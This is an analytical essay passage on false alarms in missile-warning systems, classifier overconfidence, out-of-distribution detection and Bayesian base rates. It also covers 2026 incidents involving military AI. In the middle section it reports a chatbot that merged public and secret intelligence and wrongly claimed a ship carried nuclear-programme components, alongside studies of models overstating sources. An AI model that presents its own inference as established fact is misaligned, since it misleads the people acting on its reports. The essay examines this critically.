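An American radar had made a similar error four years earlier, in the alarm of 3 October 1979 that Colonel Odom found chilling. He wrote that morning, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), that the radar, at Mount Hebo in Oregon, indicated a submarine's missile "with high confidence" and predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off the coast. Open sea would have been a strange target for a nuclear missile. No second radar confirmed the track, and once the predicted time of impact had passed, the duty officer decided not to bring in Brzezinski and the defense secretary.

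Hart and Goldwater concluded a year later that the object was a falling rocket body. That would explain the mistake, because the object's path would have met the ground as a missile's does, but it is not certain. Two days after the alarm, *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (Odom, 1979) told Brzezinski that further investigation had made a falling Soviet object look less probable, and that the software should have been able to tell such an object from a missile. Odom thought the cause might never be known. Hart and Goldwater's answer is more likely to be right because they had another year of investigation to draw on, but they do not explain what settled the question.

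Odom's first memo also shows how the phrase "high confidence" can mislead. A few weeks earlier, another radar system had reported a track with high confidence. The radar was tracking a falling space object, so the report was accurate, as Odom noted. The "high confidence" was justified for the object's position and motion, but a listener could easily take it to mean that the object was a missile.

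In January 1995, Russian radars detected an unfamiliar object, a research rocket launched from a Norwegian island to study the northern lights. Scientists had often fired rockets from there, but this one, a Black Brant XII, was much larger than the others. By the time it rose above the radars' horizon, its third stage was trailing behind it at about the distance and speed of a discarded stage from an American Trident missile. It then ejected its nose cone at about the height and speed at which a Trident would. Forden and colleagues consider it nearly certain that the radars' computers were programmed to raise an alarm at this combination.

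Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but Podvig thinks the radar operators most likely never received the notice. The notice would have let them identify the rocket at once, which they could not do from the radar data.

### Distribution shift and calibration

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was built or trained on and those it receives in use. It can happen even when the equipment is working perfectly. For example, from 1977 to early 1981 Oko's experimental satellites followed orbits from which they could not see the operational missile fields. Podvig thinks they were watching test launches from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Controllers then moved the orbits about 34 degrees east so that the satellites could watch the fields. The viewing angles were very similar, but the clouds, the ground and the position of the Sun differed from those the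 engineers had been studying.

Forden suggests that the alignment of September 1983 may have been the first since Oko entered service. Cosmos 1382 had been in orbit since June 1982, so it had already passed one September equinox, when the Sun is in about the same position. But a glint also requires high cloud in the right place, and the engineers could have learned very little from a year without a glint about how often to expect one.

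Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives 2,000 verdicts with 99.9 per cent confidence, about two of them will be wrong. If 100 are wrong, the system is right only 95 per cent of the time and is overconfident. To measure calibration, engineers group a system's past verdicts by stated confidence and compare the confidence in each group with how often those verdicts were right.

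A well-calibrated system isn't necessarily useful. Suppose one signal in a hundred is a real launch. A program that gives every signal a 1 per cent chance of being a launch is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a real launch the same probability as a cloud.

A detector can also lose its calibration when its inputs change. Suppose a launch detector has been right 99.9 per cent of the time when it reported 99.9 per cent confidence, always in ordinary lighting. Then, in a month with unusual lighting, it reports the same confidence for 50 real test launches and 50 reflections. It is now right only half the time at that confidence level, although its program has not changed.

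A rating as high as 99.9 per cent is difficult even to verify. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be 95 per cent sure that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 error-free trials, and the result applies only to inputs like those in the trials.

### How a classifier becomes surer as it moves into the unknown

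One would hope that a system would become less confident as its inputs became less familiar. Many neural networks do the opposite. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. When it classifies an input, it calculates a score for each possible class and converts the scores into percentages. With two classes, such as "launch" and "background", the usual conversion raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. The confidence in the class with the higher score is then

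$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

where *d* is the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a gap of 7 gives 99.9 per cent. The formula depends only on the gap. It does not measure how far the input is from anything in the training data.

A simple detector might use only the brightness of a spot. In its training data, background spots have a brightness of about 2 and missile exhausts about 6. It learns to calculate the gap by subtracting 4 from the brightness and doubling the result. A typical missile then has a gap of 4 and gets a confidence of 98.2 per cent. A cloud that reflects the Sun directly might have a brightness of 20. Its gap is 32, so the detector gives a chance of less than one in 70 trillion that it is not a missile. The training data showed only that missiles were brighter than the background, and the detector extended that rule to a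 brightness at which it had no examples of either.

None of the accounts of Oko explains how its computer calculated a reliability rating, so this may not be what happened in 1983. But any program that treats a stronger signal as better evidence of a missile could make the same mistake.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network makes highly confident predictions almost everywhere far from its training data. Its basic unit, the ReLU, passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input.

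Now take an input *x* and multiply it by a larger and larger number *t*, which is like turning up the brightness of a whole image. The input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between two scores is

$$d(t) = mt + c$$

where *m* and *c* are constants that depend on the network and on the direction of *x*. Unless *m* happens to be exactly zero, the gap keeps growing, one class pulls ahead, and the confidence approaches 100 per cent. For *m* to be zero, two sets of learned numbers would have to cancel exactly in that direction, which almost never happens.

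*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that a network cannot become arbitrarily confident about a real image, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. This limit helps less than it may seem to, since a gap of 7 between scores is already enough for 99.9 per cent confidence. Many newer networks, including most language models, also rescale the signals between their layers, which keeps their scores from growing without limit. The proof therefore does not apply to them directly, but they can still be confident and wrong.

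Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing every gap by a constant, which they choose by testing the network on known cases. With a constant of 2, a gap of 7 becomes 3.5 and the confidence falls from 99.9 to 97 per cent. This can work well for familiar inputs, but the cloud's gap of 32 becomes 16, which still leaves the detector's confidence above 99.9999 per cent.

### Teaching a system to recognise the unfamiliar

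The simplest way to screen out unfamiliar inputs is to reject any that the network classifies with less than a minimum confidence. This works when the network is unsure about strange inputs, but not when it is confident about them, as with the bright cloud. Hein and colleagues therefore added inputs unrelated to the task during training and penalised the network for being confident about them. Random examples cannot cover every possible input, so their stronger method searches near each one for the input on which the network is most confident and penalises its confidence there. They found that this greatly reduced confidence far from the training data without making the network worse at its original task.

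A later method adds an extra class for inputs far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that with this class a network can't become arbitrarily confident in the original classes, and that in ReLU networks the extra class dominates once inputs are far enough away. This is possible because the original classes' scores grow at most in proportion to distance, so an extra-class score that grew with the square of the distance, for example, would eventually overtake them.

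The guarantee covers only inputs that are far away on the features the network measures. A reflection with a brightness of 6, the same as a missile's, would not be far away for a detector that measures only brightness. To tell the two apart, the detector would need another measurement, such as how the spot moves, and the engineers would have to think of including it.

Another approach is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same task, each with a different random start or a different sample of the data. The networks tend to agree on familiar inputs, because they were all trained to fit similar examples, and may disagree elsewhere. Suppose five networks give an odd signal gaps of 7, 6, 8, −3 and −5 in favour of a launch. Three put the probability of a launch above 99 per cent and two put it below 5 per cent. The average is about 61 per cent, which is a clear sign that the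 classification may be unreliable. But agreement doesn't prove that an input is familiar. If all five networks learned that missiles are brighter than the background, all five will classify the cloud as a missile with high confidence.

Conformal prediction takes a different route. Instead of trying to improve the network's confidence, it uses the network's past errors to produce a set of possible answers that will include the right one at a chosen rate. For a rate of 90 per cent, the steps might be as follows:

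1. Engineers set aside 99 examples that the network has not trained on and whose true class they know.
2. For each example, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the network's confidence in the true class.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For each new input, the system lists every class whose error score would be 0.8 or less, which means every class with a confidence of at least 20 per cent.

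If the network gives a new signal a 70 per cent chance of being a launch, the system lists both "launch" and "background", leaving the case undecided. If the network gives it a 95 per cent chance, the system lists only "launch". The 90 per cent rate holds because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its error score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90.

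The method is attractive because its guarantee holds however the network works, but the new case must come from the same source as the old ones, so a distribution shift removes the guarantee. The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If one signal in 10,000 is a launch, a system that always lists only "background" will be right 99.99 per cent of the time and will miss every launch. Engineers can ask for a separate guarantee for launches, but they would need at least 99 examples of launches for a rate of 99 per cent, and at least 999 for 99.9 per cent.

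All of these methods can lead to abstention, in which the system gives no verdict and usually passes the case to a person. Abstention reduces errors but leaves more cases undecided. Suppose a detector makes 50 errors in 1,000 signals, and 40 of them are among the 200 signals about which it is least confident. If it abstains on those 200, it makes 10 errors in the other 800, and its error rate falls from 5 per cent to 1.25 per cent. The gain depends on errors being concentrated among the low-confidence signals. The five launches reported in 1983 had the highest rating, so they would have been among the last cases on which such a detector abstained.

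An abstaining system also needs a rule for what to do when it abstains. If it stays silent, it will miss any real attack it is unsure about, and if it sounds the alarm, it may add another false alarm. Passing the case to a person avoids both errors only if that person has other information and enough time to use it. Petrov had the satellite's picture and a view about how wars begin, but an operator who received only the rating could have done little with it.

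### Too few disasters to learn from

Engineers can make a system familiar with more inputs by giving it more examples, and a missile-warning system soon collects many harmless ones. According to Hart and Goldwater, duty officers met 78 times in 1979 and 69 times in the first half of 1980 to discuss detections that might have threatened North America. None was an attack. Those 147 cases could help engineers reject similar false alarms, but engineers could not use them to measure how often the system would miss a real attack, because there had never been one.

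Engineers have examples of some parts of a missile attack. Countries test missiles in peacetime, and American satellites compared each new heat source with those of Soviet missiles they had observed before. But a test usually involves one missile or a few, while an attack might involve hundreds, with overlapping exhausts and an enemy trying to jam the sensors. A detector that recognises every test launch might still fail under those conditions.

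Simulated data can fill some of the gap. A computer can simulate thousands of attacks of different sizes and every arrangement of the Sun, satellite and clouds that occurs in a year. Forden and colleagues used orbital calculations to reconstruct the alignment of 1983, so a simulation could in principle have found it before the first satellite flew. But the programmer would have had to include clouds that act like mirrors. If all the simulated clouds had scattered light evenly, no glint would have appeared in a full year of lighting conditions, and engineers might have concluded that the detector was safe.

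Simulation is therefore good for combining known effects in unexpected ways, but it can't supply an effect that its programmers left out. It is also a poor guide to how common each situation is, because the programmers choose that too. If half of the simulated signals are attacks, a network trained on them will greatly overestimate how likely an attack is. A network may also learn to rely on quirks of the simulation. If the simulated missiles have smoother outlines than real ones, it can score perfectly in simulated tests by detecting smooth outlines, and then fail on a real missile.

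Experience can reveal what the programmers omitted. After 1983, Soviet engineers rewrote the program to filter out reflections, according to Russia Matters. By 2000, Forden and colleagues wrote, the Russians had more than 15 years of observations of natural phenomena to use in designing new systems. Each false alarm adds to this record and makes another from the same cause less likely, but the record covers only events that have already happened.

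A real nuclear attack would not be in the training data either. A system that is good at recognising unfamiliar inputs should therefore flag both an attack and a strange reflection as unfamiliar. The flag would give an officer reason to disregard the computer's confidence, but it would not help the officer decide whether the missiles were real.

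## Language models that misread intelligence

In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report had identified its cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report, which an analyst had produced with a chatbot, was wrong. Chatbots run on language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. Cold War warning computers turned radar echoes and spots of light into a count of missiles, whereas a language model can turn a pile of documents into a written conclusion, and if it misreads them, the error appears in ordinary prose.

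### The Chinese ship

CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) made the incident public on 18 September. It began with intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's account, a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot to assess this intelligence. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

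Commanders treated the report as accurate. All four of CNN's sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military planes were in the air, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake. They halted the operation, and the ship continued on its way.

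One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". This claim is hard to assess because nobody has said publicly who had to approve the boarding or whether they had approved it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, and that a wider conflict was possible in the wrong circumstances. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 led only to precautions. This error went further in one respect, because a team was preparing to board a particular foreign ship.

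CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may not matter much, since a former official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that it is also unclear what checks the report passed on its way to the boarding team, and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had added its own interpretation. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii answered CNN's questions.

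The whole account therefore rests on four unnamed people who spoke to one news organisation, CNN. Many outlets have repeated it, but they cite the same sources, and some details have changed in the retelling. TechRadar's headline turned components of a weapons programme into "nuclear arms on board". The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed the public and secret material to the chatbot, whereas in other versions the chatbot combined them. The difference matters because an analyst who chose the documents would at least have known what the answer was based on, while one who let the chatbot find them might not.

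### Where the provenance was lost

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what people or machines have done to it since. Suppose a manifest lists 40 crates of vacuum pumps, an intercepted message shows that the buyer wants them urgently, and a public register links the buyer's address to a research institute in Iran. Vacuum pumps have many ordinary uses, but they are also useful for enriching uranium, and a chatbot concludes that these pumps are for enrichment. A report with full provenance would give the source of each fact and mark the conclusion as the chatbot's inference, so the reader could see that the inference was weak even though the facts were solid.

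Suppose the report contains only the sentence "The ship is carrying enrichment equipment", with references to the manifest, the message and the register. A careful reader could look up all three, find them genuine, and still form a false belief.

Something like this may have happened when the chatbot combined its sources. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, describes the general effect in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. His hypothetical AI system reads maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, and works out which military units will soon have trouble, although none of the documents contains that assessment. Lee was worried about secrecy, because the conclusion could be more sensitive than any of the documents. Such a conclusion is also harder to check, because there is no original to compare it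 with.

The standard format then hid the problem, because it made the conclusion look like any other intelligence report, and readers would have assumed that an analyst had weighed the evidence in the usual way. If the conclusion had arrived as text pasted from a chat window, a commander might have asked where it came from. Officials did eventually trace its source, but they had to investigate to find it, when the report should have stated it.

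Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, discussed the case with Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. She said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, but that with AI "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see the sources behind it.

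Without knowing the real cargo, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the chatbot invented the nuclear components or read too much into an ambiguous entry. News reports usually call the error a hallucination, meaning that the model made something up, and that may be right. An invented item is fairly easy to catch because it appears in none of the documents, while an overstatement is harder to catch because the documents partly support it.

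### Why a false report is harder to reject than a false reading

Officers often rejected the earlier false alarms because the output looked wrong or did not fit the situation. The missile counts of June 1980 followed no sensible sequence, and the Moon set off the alarm at Thule while Khrushchev was in New York. Neither kind of doubt would have helped much with the ship. The United States had gone to war over its vow to keep nuclear weapons from Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, so its officers had reason to look for a shipment of nuclear components. Knowing this context made the false claim more believable.

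Petrov's screen showed "launch" and a reliability rating, and he had to decide for himself whether an attack made sense. A written intelligence report can also explain what the cargo is for, who wants it and how the evidence fits together, and a language model can write such an explanation as fluently for a false conclusion as for a true one.

A language model's report doesn't come with an error rate. A radar does the same job all day, so engineers can count its false alarms and tell its users what to expect. Users may ask a language model about a ship's cargo and then about a general's speech, and its accuracy on one is a poor guide to its accuracy on the other. They can ask it for a probability, but they can't tell how reliable the number is unless someone has checked the model's calibration on similar questions.

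A cargo ship moves slowly enough to leave time for checking, unlike a missile. At 15 knots it covers about 670 km in a day, so officers could probably have spent an hour tracing the claim to its sources before any aircraft took off. Some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI pressures analysts to produce reports faster. MeriTalk reported that a Pentagon team has built a tool that cuts the time for one kind of report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The team's leader said this gives officials more time to respond to events. It may, but a person who used to write three such reports an hour could now produce 40, and if each took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take nearly seven hours.

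### How often models overstate their evidence

Researchers have measured how often public models overstate their sources, though on easier material than intercepted messages. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. Three models, including ChatGPT-4o, drew broader conclusions than the texts supported in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. A typical overstatement turns "the drug worked in this trial" into "the drug works". Telling the models to be accurate did not solve the problem. Human summaries were much less likely to overgeneralise.

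For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists check about 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common fault was sourcing, with serious problems such as missing or misleading attributions in 31 per cent of answers. Another fault was major factual error, which affected 20 per cent.

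Both studies tested models that are now well behind the best, and The Maritime Executive notes that recent frontier models invent results less often. Neither study gave the models secret reports that contradicted one another, so their percentages can't be applied to intelligence work. The only evidence of how common such errors are there is a statement by one of CNN's sources that the ship was not an isolated case.

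Even a very low error rate would matter at the scale the US military now uses these tools. More than 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, within five months, entering tens of millions of prompts. If there were 20 million prompts and only one in a million led to a serious falsehood in a formal report, there would be 20 such reports. Nobody has established whether the analyst in the ship case used this platform. CNN's sources said that the government has no single standard for verifying what its AI tools produce.

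### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers. What investigators found looks more like a failure to keep a database up to date than an AI error, although many people immediately blamed AI.

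The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American records still listed it as a military site. Satellite images showed a fence and a separate entrance by 2016, and a football pitch and brightly painted walls by 2018. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the record.

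The targeting staff reportedly used seven-year-old images, which would date from about 2019. The pitch and the walls were already there by then, so even these images should have raised doubts if someone had examined them closely.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. Three people told CNN that the targeting platform had built-in alerts to recheck old records, and that commanders in a hurry set them aside, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, so the alerts may have appeared on so many records that they did little to single out the school.

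The mistake was in the records before AI was involved. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, planned strikes using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines more than 150 sources of data. The Minab site went into Maven with an old, false label that people had failed to correct, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven also uses language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to summarise documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not show that Claude picked out the school, and no published finding suggests that any model mistook evidence of a school for evidence of a base.

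AI is still part of the explanation. Maven reduced hours of staff work to a few minutes, which helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and left little time to examine each one. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation also told the Los Angeles Times that some staff had relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated information. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

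The two accounts of the warnings appear to conflict. In one, staff trusted the software to flag old data, and in the other, it did flag the data and commanders went ahead anyway. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in the targeting databases and the staff who relied on Maven never saw them, but the Pentagon has not published the report that might settle this. In October, officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As with the ship, most of the evidence therefore comes from anonymous sources.

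The people who used the database were still responsible for Minab, even though the database failed. UN investigators concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Unlike in the ship case, the system had kept at least enough provenance to show that records were old. The commanders could have ordered a new check on any fixed site that carried an alert, or left it off the first day's list.

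### Using AI to check the evidence

Minab is also the best argument for using machines more to check intelligence. In March, Albergotti (2026) argued in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people had made an error AI would probably have avoided. The school appeared in Iranian business listings, and a simple internet search could have found it. Albergotti wrote before investigators described the over-reliance on Maven, so the headline understates how much people's use of the software was to blame. But the point about the search is good. When the Pentagon set out in 2017 to update several thousand old targets in North Korea, the critical records alone took more than a year. A program could compare every record with public maps in far less time and pass the mismatches to a person.

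Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it doesn't include how many errors the feature missed or how many accurate records it flagged by mistake.

Using a language model to look for contradictions is safer than using it to draw conclusions, because if it wrongly flags a target, an analyst only spends a few minutes on a second look. The same method might have helped with the ship, if a program had listed each claim in the report beside the passage that supported it and left a blank beside any claim without one. The model might misjudge whether a passage supports a claim, but a person could read the passage and decide.

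Staff may assume that a target with no flag has passed inspection, which is close to the mistake some of them made with Maven. What the program finds also depends on which sources it can read. If it had searched only the official database, it would have found the Minab site listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. It would have needed the analyst's note from 2019, a recent photograph or a public map to find the school.

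## How likely an alarm is to be true

How likely an alarm is to be true depends on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs in a given period. If attacks are much rarer than false alarms, nearly all alarms will be false, even in a system that detects 99 per cent of attacks.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose a country suffers one nuclear attack a century on average, and its warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises one false alarm a year. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Over a century, the system would produce an average of 0.99 true alarms and 100 false ones, so any given alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance (0.99 in 100.99) of being true.

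The general formula, Bayes' rule, comes from calculating one probability in two ways. The chance that a day brings both an attack and an alarm is the chance of an attack times the chance of an alarm if there is an attack. It is also the chance of an alarm times the chance of an attack if there is an alarm. Setting these equal and dividing by the chance of an alarm gives

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{attack})\times P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{alarm})}$$

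where the vertical bar means "given". The bottom line includes both true and false alarms.

Now suppose a crisis makes an attack a hundred times more likely, so that the country could expect one a year if the crisis lasted. The system would then produce 0.99 true alarms and one false alarm a year, so an alarm that looked the same as before on the officer's screen would be about 50 per cent likely to be real.

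The rule is easier to apply with odds. In this example an alarm is about 360 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 360. In ordinary times the odds rise from 1 in 36,500 to about 1 in 100, and in the crisis they rise from 1 in 365 to about even. The alarm is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the odds before the alarm were 100 times as high in the crisis.

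Even if the system caught every attack, the chance that a peacetime alarm was real would still be about 1 per cent. Cutting false alarms to one a decade would raise it to 9 per cent.

The crisis calculation assumes that false alarms stay as rare as before, but they may become more common if officers start to act on weaker signs. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair as saying that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence could already count as one of the two, so a false alarm from a single sensor could be enough to produce a high-confidence warning.

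Bayes' rule supports taking an alarm more seriously when tension is high, but not giving tension as much weight as confirmation from a second sensor. If NORAD's duty officers held 78 meetings a year to assess possible threats, as they did in 1979, then even in a crisis where attacks came once a year, only about one in 80 of those threats would be real.

### Why nobody knows the base rate

No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so the frequency of such attacks cannot be measured. Years of peace set only a loose upper limit. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an accidental nuclear war rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only an average risk above about 8 per cent a year. The same calculation applies to deliberate attacks, so the record is consistent with one attack every 13 years or one every 10,000. In the worked example, an alarm would be about 7 per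 cent likely to be real at the first rate and about 0.01 per cent at the second.

Even this limit is based on the assumption that the risk was the same every year. The risk in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, was surely much higher than in an average year of the 1990s, so an average over several decades is a poor guide to either.

An officer still has to start from some probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, points out that imprecise and contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the choices. The odds form of the rule helps here because it separates the starting odds from the factor by which an alarm multiplies them. After some years of operation, engineers can count a system's false alarms and estimate that factor, but the starting odds have to come from a judgement about the political situation.

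### When the system itself is broken

When a computer reports an attack with 99.9 per cent confidence, that figure leaves out the chance that its sensors, program or circuits do not work as the designers intended.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the same gap in scientific safety reports. A report may put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

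They note that the effect is symmetric, so doubt about the argument also pulls very high estimates down. For an alarm, let *c* be the machine's stated confidence, *w* the chance that the system is working as modelled, and *b* the background belief, meaning the chance of an attack as one would judge it without the machine. Then

$$P(\text{attack})=c\,w+b\,(1-w)$$

If *c* is 99.9 per cent, *w* is 90 per cent and *b* is 1 in 36,500, the result is 89.9 per cent. If *w* drops to 50 per cent, the result does too. Because *b* is so small in peacetime, the result can hardly exceed *w*, and it makes little difference whether the machine reports 99 per cent or 99.999 per cent. Petrov's 50-50 estimate in effect gave the computer an even chance of working properly.

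The value of *w* has to take account of the alarm itself, which can lower it drastically. On an ordinary morning, the system is almost certainly working. But if a fault makes it report an attack with 99.9 per cent confidence once every ten years, and a real attack happens once a century, then each century brings ten false reports and one true one. When a report appears, the chance that the system is working is therefore only about 1 in 11, and the formula gives a 9 per cent chance of an attack. In the crisis, with attacks a hundred times more likely, the chance of an attack given the same report would be about 91 per cent.

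Ord and colleagues estimate how often an argument fails by considering its theory, model and calculations separately. A warning system can fail in similar ways. The software at Thule used a model that left out the Moon, while in June 1980 NORAD's model was fine but a chip corrupted the results. Such failures can occur even when the stakes are high and the scientists are good. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model. The yield was 15 megatons, compared with the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

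Small chances of error also add up over a long chain of steps. One safety analysis of a particle collider took about 30 steps to reach an estimated risk below two in a billion a year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is far more than the risk it reported. The analysis did have a gap, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years.

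Numbers like these can't be transferred directly to a radar network, but a warning system also has many steps. An engineer who wants others to believe its 99.9 per cent figure has to show that the whole chain fails less than once for every thousand real attacks it reports, and no peacetime record could show that.

### Whether this would excuse ignoring every alarm

An officer could seemingly dismiss every alarm on the grounds that the system might be broken. Ord and colleagues answer a related objection, that their argument would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that nobody has any reason to think dropping the pencil is more dangerous than not dropping it, so the two risks cancel. The risks don't cancel in this way for an alarm, because an alarm is a reason to fear one outcome more than the other.

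An alarm from the faulty system described above leaves a 9 per cent chance of an attack, compared with 1 in 36,500 for that day before the alarm. The alarm is probably false, but it raises the probability of an attack more than 3,000-fold. Whether 9 per cent is enough to act on depends on the consequences of the action, and starting a bomber's engines requires far less certainty than firing a missile.

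The doubt also applies when the system is quiet. The example system misses 1 per cent of attacks when it is working. If it is out of order on one day in 20 without anyone knowing, it misses about 6 per cent, so when the screen is quiet, an attack is about six times as likely as the system's designers believe. An officer who raises the possibility of a fault only when an alarm sounds is using the argument selectively.

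The objection is partly right, however. If attacks come once a century, an alarm from a single system would be 90 per cent likely to be true only if false alarms of every kind, including those from faults, came less than about once in 900 years. By the 3/*n* rule for error-free trials, engineers would need some 2,700 years without a false alarm to establish this. So in peacetime no single system's record can justify that much confidence in its alarms. An officer should take such an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence, which Ord and colleagues also recommend. A second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are flawed, but never removes it.

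People may also choose *w* to suit the conclusion they want. A commander who hopes an alarm is false can easily think of a fault that might have caused it. Counting past false alarms and agreeing beforehand how much to trust each type of alarm makes this harder.

### The record of missile warnings

Duty officers in the American missile-warning system held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983 to judge possible threats, 999 in all, according to figures that Barrett and colleagues use. This total excludes routine conferences. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 of those in 1979 alone, many of them about changes to the sensors. Some of the possible threats were real missiles on test flights. Brown told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that officers quickly dismissed Soviet test launches because their tracks generally pointed in harmless directions.

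Only six of the 999 led to the more senior threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference. Six in seven years is close to the rate of one false alarm a year in the worked example. If there were one attack a century, a threat assessment conference would have had roughly a 1 per cent chance of concerning a real attack, and an ordinary missile display conference about a 0.01 per cent chance. Most of the difference comes from what officers learned between the two stages.

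*Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes a threat assessment conference that the Pentagon called on 21 June 1978. It lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer error in a radar system called PARCS. Odom thought an attack had been very unlikely because PARCS was one of the last sensors in the sequence, watching for missiles near the end of their flight, after the satellites and more distant radars should already have detected them. Because the alarm came in the wrong order, it was much weaker evidence of an attack than a satellite report followed by a radar report.

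The counts support firmer conclusions about the early stage than the later one. If the 999 early-stage conferences were independent trials under the same conditions, the fact that none involved an attack would give 95 per cent confidence that the chance of the next conference involving a real one was below about 0.3 per cent. The same calculation for the six threat assessment conferences gives a limit of about 39 per cent. Conditions may also have changed since the mid-1980s, when NORAD last released such figures.

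### BioWatch

BioWatch, a later American system for detecting biological weapons, has a similar record. The Department of Homeland Security started it in 2003, and it draws air through filters in more than 30 cities. Workers take the filters to laboratories, where a test copies any genetic material that matches a dangerous microbe until there is enough to detect. If a screening test and a second, confirming test are both positive, the laboratory declares an "actionable result".

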